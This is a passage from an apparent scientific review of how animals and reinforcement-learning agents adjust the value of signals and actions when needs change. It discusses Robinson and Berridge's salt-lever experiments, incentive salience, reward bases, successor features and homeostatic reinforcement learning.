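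The players also did not have to use values from one need in another, since they learned about the aliens' changing payoffs afresh in each session. But faster learning during hunger could make promiscuous generalisation worse. With equal learning rates, the agent that has no input for need, and is hungry on half its presses and thirsty on the other half, has cached values of 0.50 for pellets and 0.80 for sugar solution. If it learned three times as fast when hungry, rewards from hungry presses would get three-quarters of the weight in each average. The values would then be 0.75 and 0.70, and the agent would press for pellets even when thirsty.

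## Instant change without relearning in the salt experiments, 2009 to 2024

If an outcome has always been disgusting, a cached value learned from it should keep an animal away even after a new need makes the outcome worth having. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in twelve rats with a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Unlike Krieckhaus and Wolf's thirsty rats, which had worked for their salty drinks, these rats had the solution squirted into their mouths through a tube, because rats will not usually drink anything that salty.

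### A lever that signalled salt

Before each squirt of salt solution, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. Eight seconds later the lever withdrew and the solution arrived. A second lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect, so they were Pavlovian signals, unlike the levers that rats in earlier experiments had pressed to earn something. The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

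After at least fifty pairings of each lever with its solution, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The rats had never been short of sodium before. The levers then came out as usual, but no solution followed.

None of the rats had tasted the solution since the injections, but the first time the salt lever appeared, they went up to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. Over 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant.

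A rise in general drive does not explain this, because the rats still ignored the third lever. The sugar lever did not become more attractive either, though it was already so attractive that a small rise might have been hard to see. A generalisation decrement could have weakened the rats' avoidance of the salt lever, but it would not have made them run to it. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive, but this does not explain how they knew to approach the salt lever rather than the third one.

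Later that day the experimenters again gave the rats the salt solution after the lever. The rats now showed about forty times as many signs of enjoying it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. But the lever became no more attractive after they tasted the solution, so tasting seems to have added nothing here, although it had been decisive for Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats.

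The rats then had several days of free access to salt, which restored their sodium. When the salt lever next appeared, again without the solution, it had lost most of its attraction. The lever's value therefore depended on the rats' need at the time. This result is weaker evidence that value can change without tasting the solution in the new state, because the rats had learned during training how it tasted when they had enough sodium.

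### What happened in the brain

Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats to find out which parts of the brain were active. They measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Among the rats that were short of sodium, some saw the salt lever, some tasted salt, and some saw no lever. The rest of the rats were in their normal state.

The lever and the need together increased Fos the most. Compared with the normal rats, Fos rose by about 1,700 per cent in the front part of the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Damage to this region stops Pavlovian signals from affecting rats' actions. Fos also rose by more than 600 per cent in part of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens, and by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. Dayan and Berridge point out that the need alone produced no significant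 rise in the ventral tegmental area, and at most a third as much in the accumbens. The orbitofrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, also seemed more active, but each group had so few rats that the difference could be due to chance.

Fos builds up slowly and cannot show what the neurons were responding to. A rat jumping on a lever also moves and sniffs more than one that is not. An earlier experiment by Tindell and three colleagues (2009) avoids this problem. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes how rats learned that one tone came before an intensely salty solution, another before a sugar solution and a third before nothing. Electrodes recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum. During training, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. Once the rats were short of sodium for the first time, the salt tone made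 them fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in the new state. The response to the other two tones did not increase. A rat cannot approach or nibble a tone, so the firing is unlikely to have come from the rat's movements.

The recordings do not show that the tone's value went from negative to positive. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a disgusting signal and a meaningless one may look much the same. Zhang and colleagues also admit that the experiment could not separate wanting salt from enjoying it, since a sodium shortage increases both. Later work suggests that the ventral pallidum contributes to the behaviour. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning* summarises a 2017 experiment by Chang and colleagues in which using light to inhibit neurons there impaired the search for salt in places associated with it.

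### A factor for the state of the body

Berridge and others call the pull of a signal *incentive salience*, or "wanting", and distinguish it from the pleasure of the outcome itself. Zhang and colleagues proposed an equation for how a change of need alters it. In the notation used for temporal-difference learning, the incentive salience W of a signal is

W = f(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward that belongs directly to the signal, V(s′) is the cached value of the situation that comes next, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The new element is κ (kappa), a positive number that represents the present state of the body and brain. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and W equals the ordinary cached value. There are two versions of f:

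f(r, κ) = κ × r

f(r, κ) = r + log κ

The multiplying version suits a food that becomes more attractive as hunger grows. It cannot explain the salt lever, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one only makes it more or less negative. The adding version can take a value across zero. Suppose that the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and that nothing of value follows the salt. With natural logarithms, the two versions give

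| κ | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same state as in training) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

Letting κ be negative would also turn a bad value into a good one, but it would reverse the order of similar outcomes. If three salt solutions had values of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Zhang and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since the least bad outcome often remains the best when all of them improve. Adding the same amount to each value keeps the order.

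Because κ acts on r but not on V(s′), a change in physiological state affects only the signal immediately before the outcome. Suppose that one sound leads to a second sound, which leads to sugar worth 1, and that γ is 0.9. The first sound has a value of 0.9 and the second a value of 1. If κ rises to 3, the value of the second sound rises to 3 and the value of the first stays at 0.9, at least until the rat experiences the series again.

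Zhang and colleagues compared this with recordings from rats that had learned such a series and then received repeated doses of amphetamine, which makes the dopamine system more reactive. Neurons in the ventral pallidum had responded most to the first signal, which gives the most information about the sugar. After the drug treatment, their firing shifted towards the second signal, starting with its first presentations. The shift was larger when the rats also had amphetamine in their blood during the test. The equation predicts this if the second signal was the more "wanted" one, and the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish more often during it.

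The equation fits the salt experiment because someone can choose κ to fit, but it does not specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of sodium. More importantly, κ has to be large for the salt lever and 1 for the sugar lever at the same moment in the same rat. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which applies to its own rewards and their signals. But a brain that had stored only the number −1.3 could not tell whether the lever predicts salt, something bitter or a mild shock, so it could not tell which κ to apply.

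Berridge accepted this criticism in his later paper with Dayan. They write that the equation describes the change but doesn't propose how the brain produces it. To use the equation, an animal needs a world model, because it must know which outcome the signal predicts, how that outcome's value differs between the old need and the new one, and which situation comes next. They regard the equation as a kind of shortcut in which the animal uses its model to look one step ahead and relies on cached values for everything after that.

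### Predicting saltiness

Dayan and Berridge conclude that the salt lever must have made the rats expect the taste of salt, separately from how bad that taste had been. There is independent evidence that signals carry this kind of information. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it usually learns little about a tone that begins to accompany the light, because the tone tells it nothing new. This effect is called *blocking*. McDannald and colleagues showed in 2011 that blocking weakens if a different outcome of equal value replaces the original one when the tone appears. A learner that predicted only value would have noticed no change. (A learner with separate cached values for different kinds of reward might also have noticed it, and might also explain the salt result.)

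Besides expecting saltiness, a model-based agent also needs to know what saltiness is worth to a body short of sodium, and the rats' only memories of this solution were unpleasant. In the terms of the two-lever example, the rats had a good forward model and a blank column for sodium need, yet they behaved as if that column were filled in.

The simplest mechanism that Dayan and Berridge consider comes from Pavlov. A signal may activate some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome it predicts. If the salt lever partly activates the areas that respond to salt, then whatever makes salt attractive to a rat short of sodium could make the lever attractive too, without any search through possible futures. This would explain why the rats licked their lips at the metal lever. Similarly, pigeons peck a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water.

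The substitution can only be partial, because the response also depends on what the signal is. When the arrival of another rat predicts food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the other rat instead of trying to eat it.

### When a prediction becomes blurred

Signals do not always change value so readily. In some experiments, especially after long training, a signal for food keeps an animal working for the food after it has become worthless. The usual explanation is that the animal is relying on a cached value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that it may still be using a model whose predictions have become less detailed, which they call *defocusing*. After hundreds of pellets, a rat may expect "something tasty" instead of a pellet with a particular flavour. If the rat then becomes ill after eating pellets, it may dislike them but still work for something tasty.

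Similarly, the smell of cooking in the street may make a person hungry before they have worked out what the food is. Like a cached value, such a completely blurred prediction indicates only that something good is coming, but it can change without the person eating the food. Someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may lose interest in such smells while walking through London. A cached value would stay the same until they had eaten there and regretted it.

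Dayan and Berridge apply the idea to an experiment by Holland. After long training and devaluation of a food, rats put their heads into the food dish less often in response to the signal for that food, but the signal still made them work harder at the action that had earned it. Dayan and Berridge propose that the rats had both a sharp and a blurred prediction of the food, and that the blurred one influenced the action. This is hard to reconcile with the signal boosting the action for that particular food, because a prediction too blurred to lose its value with the food should also have been too blurred to pick out the right action.

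A change of need would be a better test. A rat that expects "something tasty to eat" should work less when it is thirsty but not hungry, even if making it ill after one kind of pellet has no effect. Neither change should affect a cached value. Dayan and Berridge recommend experiments like this, with several kinds of reward and a switch between hunger and thirst.

Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats had to taste sugar solution before they would press a lever for it. Blurring does not explain this, because the rats remembered which outcome their lever had delivered. The only thing they had not learned was how valuable that outcome was when they were thirsty.

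### Why did the thirsty rats have to taste?

The rats in the salt experiment needed salt rather than water, and they responded to a signal, while the rats in the thirst experiments had to perform an action. Four results from the experiments already described help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Change of need | A signal for the outcome | An action that earned the outcome |
|---|---|---|
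| To a shortage of sodium | Changed its effect at once | Not sensitive to what it had earned, without tasting |
| From hunger to thirst | Remained effective at once for a nutritious drink | Sensitive to what it had earned only after tasting |

An inborn taste for sodium cannot be the whole explanation, because when Dickinson and Nicholas's rats were short of sodium, having earned salt earlier did not make them press more than having earned water did. Robinson and Berridge cite this as a case in which rats failed to infer salt's new value when they had to act to get it, and note that rats no longer fail once they have tasted salt while short of sodium.

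The table therefore suggests that the effects of signals adjust to a new need without the animal tasting the outcome in that state, but that actions do not. The result for signals under thirst is the weakest of the four, because a signal's effect could come from a cached value if it persists after the need changes. Dickinson and Balleine's comparison of signals for sugar and for salt water is more convincing, though their rats were kept thirsty during training and may also have been somewhat hungry.

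Dayan and Berridge offer an explanation for the distinction, if it holds, based on Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory that the brain relies on whichever of two estimates, model-based or cached, is less uncertain. To value an action, a rat has to judge both what the outcome is worth and how reliably the action produces it, but it can respond to a signal without judging the effect of its own behaviour. Model-based predictions may therefore be more certain for signals than for actions, and so more likely to be used instead of cached values when a need is new. On this view, rats draw on the same knowledge in both cases but use it differently. The theory would still have to explain why a rat is fairly certain about the worth of something it has only ever found disgusting.

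#### An inborn value for sodium

Sodium may still be special in one respect, because the salt rats had never experienced its value and must have got that value from some other source. The best evidence that it is inborn is still the experiment by Wolf's student on rats' first taste of salt solution. The bodily signals of sodium need also seem well suited to supplying this value. Robinson and Berridge describe how aldosterone, a hormone that rises when sodium is low, acts directly on neurons in the amygdala and the hindbrain. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is important for planning, still changed how they responded to learned cues once they needed salt.

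The rats' need for salt may not have been entirely new. A laboratory rat may occasionally have been very slightly short of sodium, and its food tastes slightly salty, so it might have learned that salt is better at such times. It would then have had to extend this lesson from faint saltiness to a solution it found revolting. That seems unlikely, because the rats in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment did not extend what they knew about drinking water when thirsty to strong sugar solution. But nobody can rule it out without controlling everything the rats eat from birth.

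#### How far away the outcome is

The salt solution arrived in the rat's mouth as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to leave the lever, walk to the magazine and open it before they could drink. The difference between signals and actions might therefore reflect their distance from the outcome.

Balleine's finding that flap pushing adjusts to a new need sooner than lever pressing supports this. Signals show a similar gradient in work by Holland and Rescorla, which Dayan and Berridge review. Rats learned to associate one signal with food directly, because it came just before the food, and another only indirectly, through the first signal. Changing the value of the food immediately altered the rats' response to the first signal but had less effect on their response to the indirect one. Zhang and colleagues' equation, which rescales only the last signal before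 the outcome, would produce the same pattern.

Corbit and Balleine's evidence for a Pavlovian boost to the last action weakens the case that Balleine's flap result shows an effect of distance. If the sight of the flap works as a signal, the result is another example of a signal's effect, not separate evidence that distance matters.

#### Dopamine

Responding to signals and learning by tasting also seem to depend differently on dopamine. Dayan and Berridge report that drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken a signal's motivating effect, and drugs that stimulate dopamine strengthen it. Incentive learning, however, proceeds normally when the receptors are blocked. One of the studies they cite for this is Wassum, Ostlund, Balleine and colleagues (2011), *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes on dopamine signaling*. If a rat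 can learn by tasting without dopamine but cannot respond fully to a signal without it, the two processes are probably separate in the brain. This is evidence that the salt rats and the thirsty rats relied on different mechanisms, though it does not explain why only one of them requires tasting.

The evidence that dopamine causes the instant change is much less clear. The rise in Fos in the ventral tegmental area fits the idea, but that experiment did not block dopamine to see whether the salt lever would still become attractive. Differences between individual rats raise a further doubt. When a lever signals that food will arrive in a dish, some rats approach the lever and others go to the dish. Flagel and colleagues found in 2011 that the signal produced a substantial rise in dopamine only in the rats that approached the lever. But Robinson and Berridge had tested most of their rats for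 this tendency beforehand, and the salt lever became equally attractive to both kinds. They suggest this is because the solution came straight into the mouth, so there was no dish to approach.

Experiments on salt itself are also hard to reconcile with a simple dopamine explanation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in rats responded to the taste of salt according to how much sodium the rats needed. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change the rats' appetite for salt, though it did change how much water they drank. In *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* (2018), stimulating dopamine neurons made mice that were short of sodium eat less of the saltiest of three jellies during the first ten minutes. Both experiments measured how much salt the animals consumed when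 it was in front of them, not how strongly a signal for salt attracted them. That attraction may depend on dopamine even if eating salt does not.

#### Learned predictions and inborn rules

Several of these findings fit together if one system predicts outcomes and another judges them against the body's needs. The first system, which includes the cortex, would learn from experience what leads to what and how well similar plans have turned out. The second, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, would contain inborn rules, such as "if sodium is low and salt is about to reach the tongue, go ahead". It would have no access to the first system's plans and would receive only simple predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste is coming. Predictions of this kind make an animal salivate in advance.

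Suppose also that these bodily predictions fade quickly when the outcome is several seconds or steps away, while learned values spread back to much earlier actions. The salt lever comes immediately before the taste, so the prediction of salt reaches the inborn system. That system produces disgust in a normal rat and approval in a rat short of sodium, without any change in what the rat has learned.

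A thirsty rat at a lever has all the knowledge it needs, but that knowledge is split between two systems. Its learning system has stored the fact that pressing leads to sugar solution, and its inborn system has a rule that drinking is good when thirsty. When the rat is deciding whether to press, the drink is still several steps away, so the inborn system receives no prediction of drinking. If the rat drinks the solution while thirsty, the learning system learns directly that the solution is worth having in that state and can then apply this to the lever.

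The same idea can explain the behavior of Dickinson and Nicholas's rats if the chamber itself triggered a prediction of salt that reached the inborn system. It also fits Dickinson's search for watermelon in Sicily.

The aftermath of such an episode is harder to explain. Someone who has gagged on watermelon may feel sick at the mere thought of eating it next week. This is a bodily reaction to a distant event, so bodily predictions cannot always fade within a few seconds, at least in people. Nobody has measured the two kinds of prediction separately in a rat deciding whether to press a lever. The account was also designed to fit results that were already known.

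A new experiment could separate the effect of distance from the outcome from the effect of using a signal or an action. Rats could learn to push a single rod left for a mildly salty drink and right for a sweet one, with each drink delivered into the mouth immediately after the push. The sight of the rod would signal both drinks equally, so it could not favour either direction. The rats would then be tested in extinction when short of sodium for the first time. If they pushed left before tasting salt in that state, this would show that actions can adjust as quickly as signals when the outcome is close enough. If they pushed equally in both directions until they had tasted salt in that state, closeness would not be enough for actions to adjust instantly.

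## Cached values divided by need, 1993 to 2025

The rats that ran to the salt lever must have stored more than a single overall value for it, but they may not have needed a full forward model. An agent can cache a separate value for each kind of reward, or cache how often it expects to reach each outcome, and then weight these predictions by its current needs when it chooses. This takes almost as little computation as looking up a single cached value, and the agent can often adjust to a new need on its first try.

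### One cached value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed that the brain divides reward into components such as food, water and salt. The agent has a separate cached value Vᵢ for each component i. It learns this value by the temporal-difference rule, using only the amount rᵢ of that component:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

To choose, the agent multiplies each value by a weight mᵢ for its current need and adds up the results:

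V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

In the two-lever example, a pellet provides one unit of food and no water, or (1, 0), and sugar solution provides 0.6 units of food and one of water, or (0.6, 1). After pressing each lever twenty times while hungry, with a learning rate of 0.2, the agent has stored (0.99, 0) for the left lever and (0.59, 0.99) for the right. It has learned about water without being thirsty, because its need affects only how it uses the stored values.

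| Weights for food and water | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar solution) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.59 | Left |
| Thirsty (0, 1) | 0 | 0.99 | Right |
| Hungry and thirsty (1, 1) | 0.99 | 1.58 | Right |
| Hungry and slightly thirsty (1, 0.2) | 0.99 | 0.79 | Left |

If the weights never change, the total equals the value that an ordinary cache would learn.

The same method reproduces the salt result. If each squirt contains one unit of salt, the salt lever's cached salt value settles at 1. If a rat with enough sodium gives salt a weight of −1, the lever is worth −1. When the rat becomes short of sodium and the weight changes to +1, the lever is worth +1 before the rat has tasted anything. The rat needs to know only how much salt to expect in total, not that a squirt of salt solution follows the lever. The method also solves a problem with Zhang and colleagues'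 equation, in which a brain that had stored only −1.3 could not tell which appetite's κ to apply.

The explanation assumes, as Millidge and colleagues state explicitly, that rats can sense how much salt they are getting and have an inborn tendency to track it even when they don't want it. Both assumptions are plausible for sodium, which rats recognise by taste. An agent that did not track salt separately would still avoid the lever.

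van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, suggest where the weight could come from. If S is the body's current level of a resource and S* is the ideal level, the need is m = S* − S. They measure how desirable a level is by −½(S* − S)², so an outcome that adds r units has a utility of

U = mr − ½r²

They simplify this to mr, which gives salt a value of zero, not a negative value, for a rat at its ideal level. The full formula also accounts for overshooting, so two units of salt are worth −2 to a rat that needs none and +4 to a rat that is three units short. This is consistent with the same solution being revolting at one time and delicious at another. However, an agent using the full formula with reward bases would need to cache an extra value for r².

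#### Too much transfer from hunger to thirst

Reward bases adjust more easily than rats do when hunger changes to thirst. The agent in the table presses for sugar solution on its first try when thirsty, but Dickinson and Dawson's rats favoured the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which need affects learning. They cite evidence that fish later prefer a stimulus they first met when hungry to an equally palatable one they met when sated. The agent multiplies both the prediction error and the resulting update by the current need, mᵢ, so the learning rate becomes α × mᵢ². If the need for water is 0.2 while the agent trains hungry, a learning rate of 0.2 becomes 0.008 for the water component, and the right lever's water value is only 0.15 after twenty presses. If the need for water is zero, the agent learns nothing about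 water.

A stored total of food and water could explain why thirsty rats did not switch, but not why tasting the solution made them switch. In one version of Dickinson and Dawson's experiment, the rats drank the solution after lever training, with the levers removed. Drinking it may have taught them that it relieves thirst, but to apply this to the lever, they had to know that the lever produced that solution, which a stored total doesn't record.

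Reward bases may describe the effects of signals better than the effects of actions. Signals for a nutritious drink motivated thirsty rats that had tasted it only when hungry. Both groups of Dickinson and Nicholas's rats pressed equally when short of sodium, as would be expected if they attached a salt value to their chamber and not to the lever. But a change of need rescales a reward basis at every distance from the outcome, so it should affect lever pressing as quickly as flap pushing, and Balleine did not find this.

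The components must also match the change in utility. When people have eaten their fill of one food, they work less for that food but keep working for another. A single food component cannot separate the two foods, so the agent would need a component for each food and, in the extreme case, one for every outcome it can tell apart.

### Caching where actions lead

Dayan had introduced the successor representation in 1993, before using it in his model of motivation. For each pair of situations, it records how often the agent expects to be in s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less:

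M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s′)]

The sum is over time steps t, and the last term is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 if it is not. The agent then multiplies each expected visit by R(s′), the utility it would find there under its current need:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

Suppose a rat pulls a chain, presses a lever, pushes a flap and reaches a pellet. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the prediction it stores for the chain is 1 for the chain itself, 0.9 for the lever, 0.81 for the flap and 0.73 for the pellet. If a pellet is worth 1, the chain is worth 0.73. Once the rat learns that a pellet is worth nothing to it, the chain's value drops to zero at the next calculation. By contrast, the agent that cached one value per action needed 27 passes to correct half of the chain's value.

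The agent can learn these predictions without knowing the probability of each separate step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the rule for a move from s to s′:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here M(s, ·) is the whole list of predictions from s, and 1ₛ is a list with 1 for s and 0 for every other situation. This is temporal-difference learning applied to visits instead of reward.

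The same paper tested such an agent in a grid version of Tolman's mazes. The agent first explored at random and then received reward several times at one spot, without travelling there. When next placed at the start, it took the shortest path to that spot. An agent that cached values for places and looked one step ahead could not do this. But when a barrier blocked a familiar route, the successor agent failed to find the detour. Its experience at the barrier corrected only the predictions it made from nearby places, while its predictions from further away still included the blocked path.

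A successor representation can explain the experiment that reward bases cannot, if having sugar solution in the mouth counts as one of the situations it predicts. A rat that drinks the solution when thirsty then learns a new R for that situation. The stored prediction connects the lever to the solution, so the lever gains value even if it was absent when the rat drank. The rat can drink the solution before or after lever training with the same result. It can therefore switch levers on its first thirsty press without searching through a tree of possible futures. The successor representation still does not explain the difference between the flap and the lever, because both lead to the same outcome with the same R.

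Keeping track of individual outcomes takes more memory. In a six-by-six grid, Millidge and colleagues' reward-bases agent stored 36 × 3 = 108 values for three kinds of object, and the successor agent stored 36 × 36 = 1,296. The two performed about equally well when the valuable object changed from time to time, though both needed some relearning after each change. Millidge and colleagues describe reward bases as a compressed successor representation. The compression discards the identity of the outcome, which a rat needs to apply what it learns by tasting.

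Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, put both methods into one framework. They describe each step by a list of features φ, which might be amounts of food and water or visits to particular places. A matching list of weights w gives the current worth of each feature. The agent then learns *successor features* ψ, the expected future total of each feature:

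reward = φ · w

ψ(s, a) = φ + γE[ψ(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The next action a′ comes from the agent's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation. Barreto and colleagues give a shift between hunger and thirst as an example of a change in w.

### A room with both food and water

The predictions in ψ and M describe what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did when it learned them, but a new need may call for different behaviour.

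Suppose room A contains a pellet, with features (1, 0), and a bowl of water, with features (0, 1). The agent can take only one per visit. Room B contains thin broth, with features (0.6, 0.6). A hungry agent tries everything a few times and then always takes the pellet in room A. Ignoring discounting, its prediction for entering room A settles at (1, 0), because each visit ends with food.

When the agent becomes thirsty, the weights change to (0, 1). It now values entering room A at 0 and entering room B at 0.6, so it chooses room B and gets the broth. If someone put it inside room A, it would choose the water, because it has tried drinking there and stored (0, 1) for that action. The mistake is in its cached value for entering room A. An agent with a forward model predicts that entering room A leads to the water, so it values entering at 1.

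Reward bases have the same limitation when the agent learns them this way. Changing the weights generally gives the agent the values of continuing its old behaviour, although Millidge and colleagues write that it immediately gives the optimal values for the new need. In their illustration, the agent had learned by moving at random, so its predictions were not tied to pursuing any one object.

#### A policy for each need

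Barreto and colleagues' solution is to store several policies with separate successor features for each. When the need changes, the agent values each action under every stored policy and picks the action with the highest value. They call this *generalised policy improvement*:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Here i runs over the stored policies. An agent that has learned one policy for hunger and another for thirst has two predictions for room A, (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the agent is thirsty, the room's value under the thirst policy is 1, so the agent goes in and drinks.

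Barreto and colleagues proved that if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy under the new weights, from any starting point. If each value is wrong by up to ε, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The agent can still miss an option that none of its policies would choose. Suppose room A also contains a slice of melon, with features (0.7, 0.7). A hungry agent prefers the pellet and a thirsty one prefers the water, so the predictions learned for these two policies don't include the melon. But the melon is the best choice when the agent is equally hungry and thirsty.

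| Agent | Room A, thirsty | Room B, thirsty | Room A, hungry and thirsty | Room B, hungry and thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, learned when hungry | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One policy for hunger and one for thirst | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Forward model | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

When it has both needs, the agent with two policies goes to room B and gets 1.2 instead of 1.4. A second theorem limits such losses. If the values are exact, the loss cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ) times the length of the largest feature list times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. In this example the last two factors are both 1, so with γ at 0.9 the limit is 20, far more than the 0.2 the agent loses. The theorem is more useful for choosing which policies to store, since it shows that the agent should have policies for needs close to those it will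 face.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and three kinds of object. The worth of each kind changed every 20,000 moves, for 250 tasks in all. On average, their agent scored more than twice as much as one that reused old policies in a different way. That second agent scored about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. They also trained a simulated robotic arm to reach four targets, and it got better at reaching eight others too. But they had given the arm's program a feature for the distance to each of the twelve targets, and an agent cannot respond to a change in the worth of something for which it has no feature. In the four-room task, the agent also did well with features it had learned from its first 20 tasks.

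#### Exploration in rats and revaluation in people

Rats may show a similar dependence on past behaviour. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated agents that explored without reward and later had to find a rewarded place. The agents learned faster when each exploration had ended at the future goal than when they had wandered freely, headed for the wrong place or not explored at all. Menezes and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Karn and Munn. In that experiment, rats that had left an empty maze each time they reached the place where food would later appear learned faster than rats that experimenters had removed from wherever they were.

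This suggests a mechanism for Tolman's idea that strong motivation narrows a rat's map. A very thirsty rat does fewer different things, so it learns predictions from a narrower range of experience. This mechanism doesn't explain Walker's thirsty rats, though, because they ran past the food, so their predictions should have included it.

In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people have the same limitation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw new sequences that began with the second picture. In one condition, the two rewards had changed places. In the other, the third pictures had changed places, but each still led to its original reward. Participants then chose between the first pictures of the two original sequences, which they had not seen since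 the change.

Swapping the rewards and swapping the third pictures both reverse which first picture is better. A successor representation adjusts when the rewards are swapped, because each first picture still leads to the same third picture. When the third pictures are swapped, its predictions from the first pictures are wrong. People had more difficulty with this swap. An agent that relied only on a successor representation would ignore it completely, so people's partial success is better explained by a mixture of stored predictions with planning or replay.

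According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people also had difficulty when a change required a different policy, as in the room with food and water. Momennejad and colleagues called this kind of inflexibility a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Unlike someone acting from ordinary habit, a person with this inflexibility can respond immediately when a familiar outcome loses its value. But the participants' needs did not change during the experiment, so applying the result to hunger and thirst is an extrapolation.

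### Networks that receive the need as an input

A neural network can also learn how needs change the value of actions, without a separate value for each component. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, trained networks to estimate Q(s, a, need) in a simulated house with four small rooms, one each for food, water, sleep and play. Each need grew by one on every step the agent didn't satisfy it, up to a maximum, and fell to zero once the agent was in the right room. On arrival and on each later step in a room, the agent received a reward equal to its corresponding need at that step.

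Alternating between two neighbouring rooms earns 1 per step. If the maximum need is at least 9, the agent does better by circling through all four rooms and spending three steps in each. It receives 9 when it returns to a room, then 0 and 1, for an average of 3.33 per step. If the maximum is 1, the same circuit averages only 0.67, and alternating is better.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with different maximum needs and gave them the needs as inputs. These networks learned to circle when needs could grow large and to alternate between two rooms when needs could not. Another 41 networks received the same rewards but no information about needs. Only one of them learned to circle, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random.

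Another network, trained on several maximum needs at once, could change its strategy without further changes to its weights. When the researchers raised the maximum to 15, which was outside the training range, the network used a slower circuit that it had not shown before. It extended what it had learned to stronger forms of the four needs in its training, but the result does not show how it would respond to a new need.

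Millidge and colleagues argue that a network that takes need as an input must learn from experience how each need affects the value of each situation, whereas an agent with reward bases has that relation built in. A rat short of sodium for the first time has no such experience. But taking need as an input has an advantage in the room with food and water, because the network can learn different behaviour for each need from the start.

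### Reward as the relief of a need

Reward bases and successor features require weights for the current need but don't specify how to calculate them. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, reward comes from restoring the balance of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the drive D as the distance between the body's current levels hᵢ and their ideal levels hᵢ*. The reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces this distance:

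D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/p)

r = D before − D after

The numbers n and p determine how sharply drive rises as the body moves away from its ideal state. With n = 4 and p = 3, a rat that is three units short of food has a drive of 4.33. A one-unit pellet reduces this to 2.52, giving a reward of 1.81. The same pellet gives a reward of 1 to a rat that is one unit short, and −1 to a rat that needs no food.

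If the first rat is also three units short of water, its drive is 5.45 before the pellet and 4.59 after it. The pellet's reward has fallen to 0.86, although the rat is just as hungry as before. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for this kind of competition between needs, such as a weaker appetite for phosphorus in animals short of calcium. Under Hull's general drive, by contrast, an additional need should make a rat work harder at everything. Both ideas could be right if a second need makes food less valuable but also makes the animal act faster.

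Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body close to its ideal state, provided that the agent discounts the future. For an agent that takes discrete steps, the total discounted reward is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

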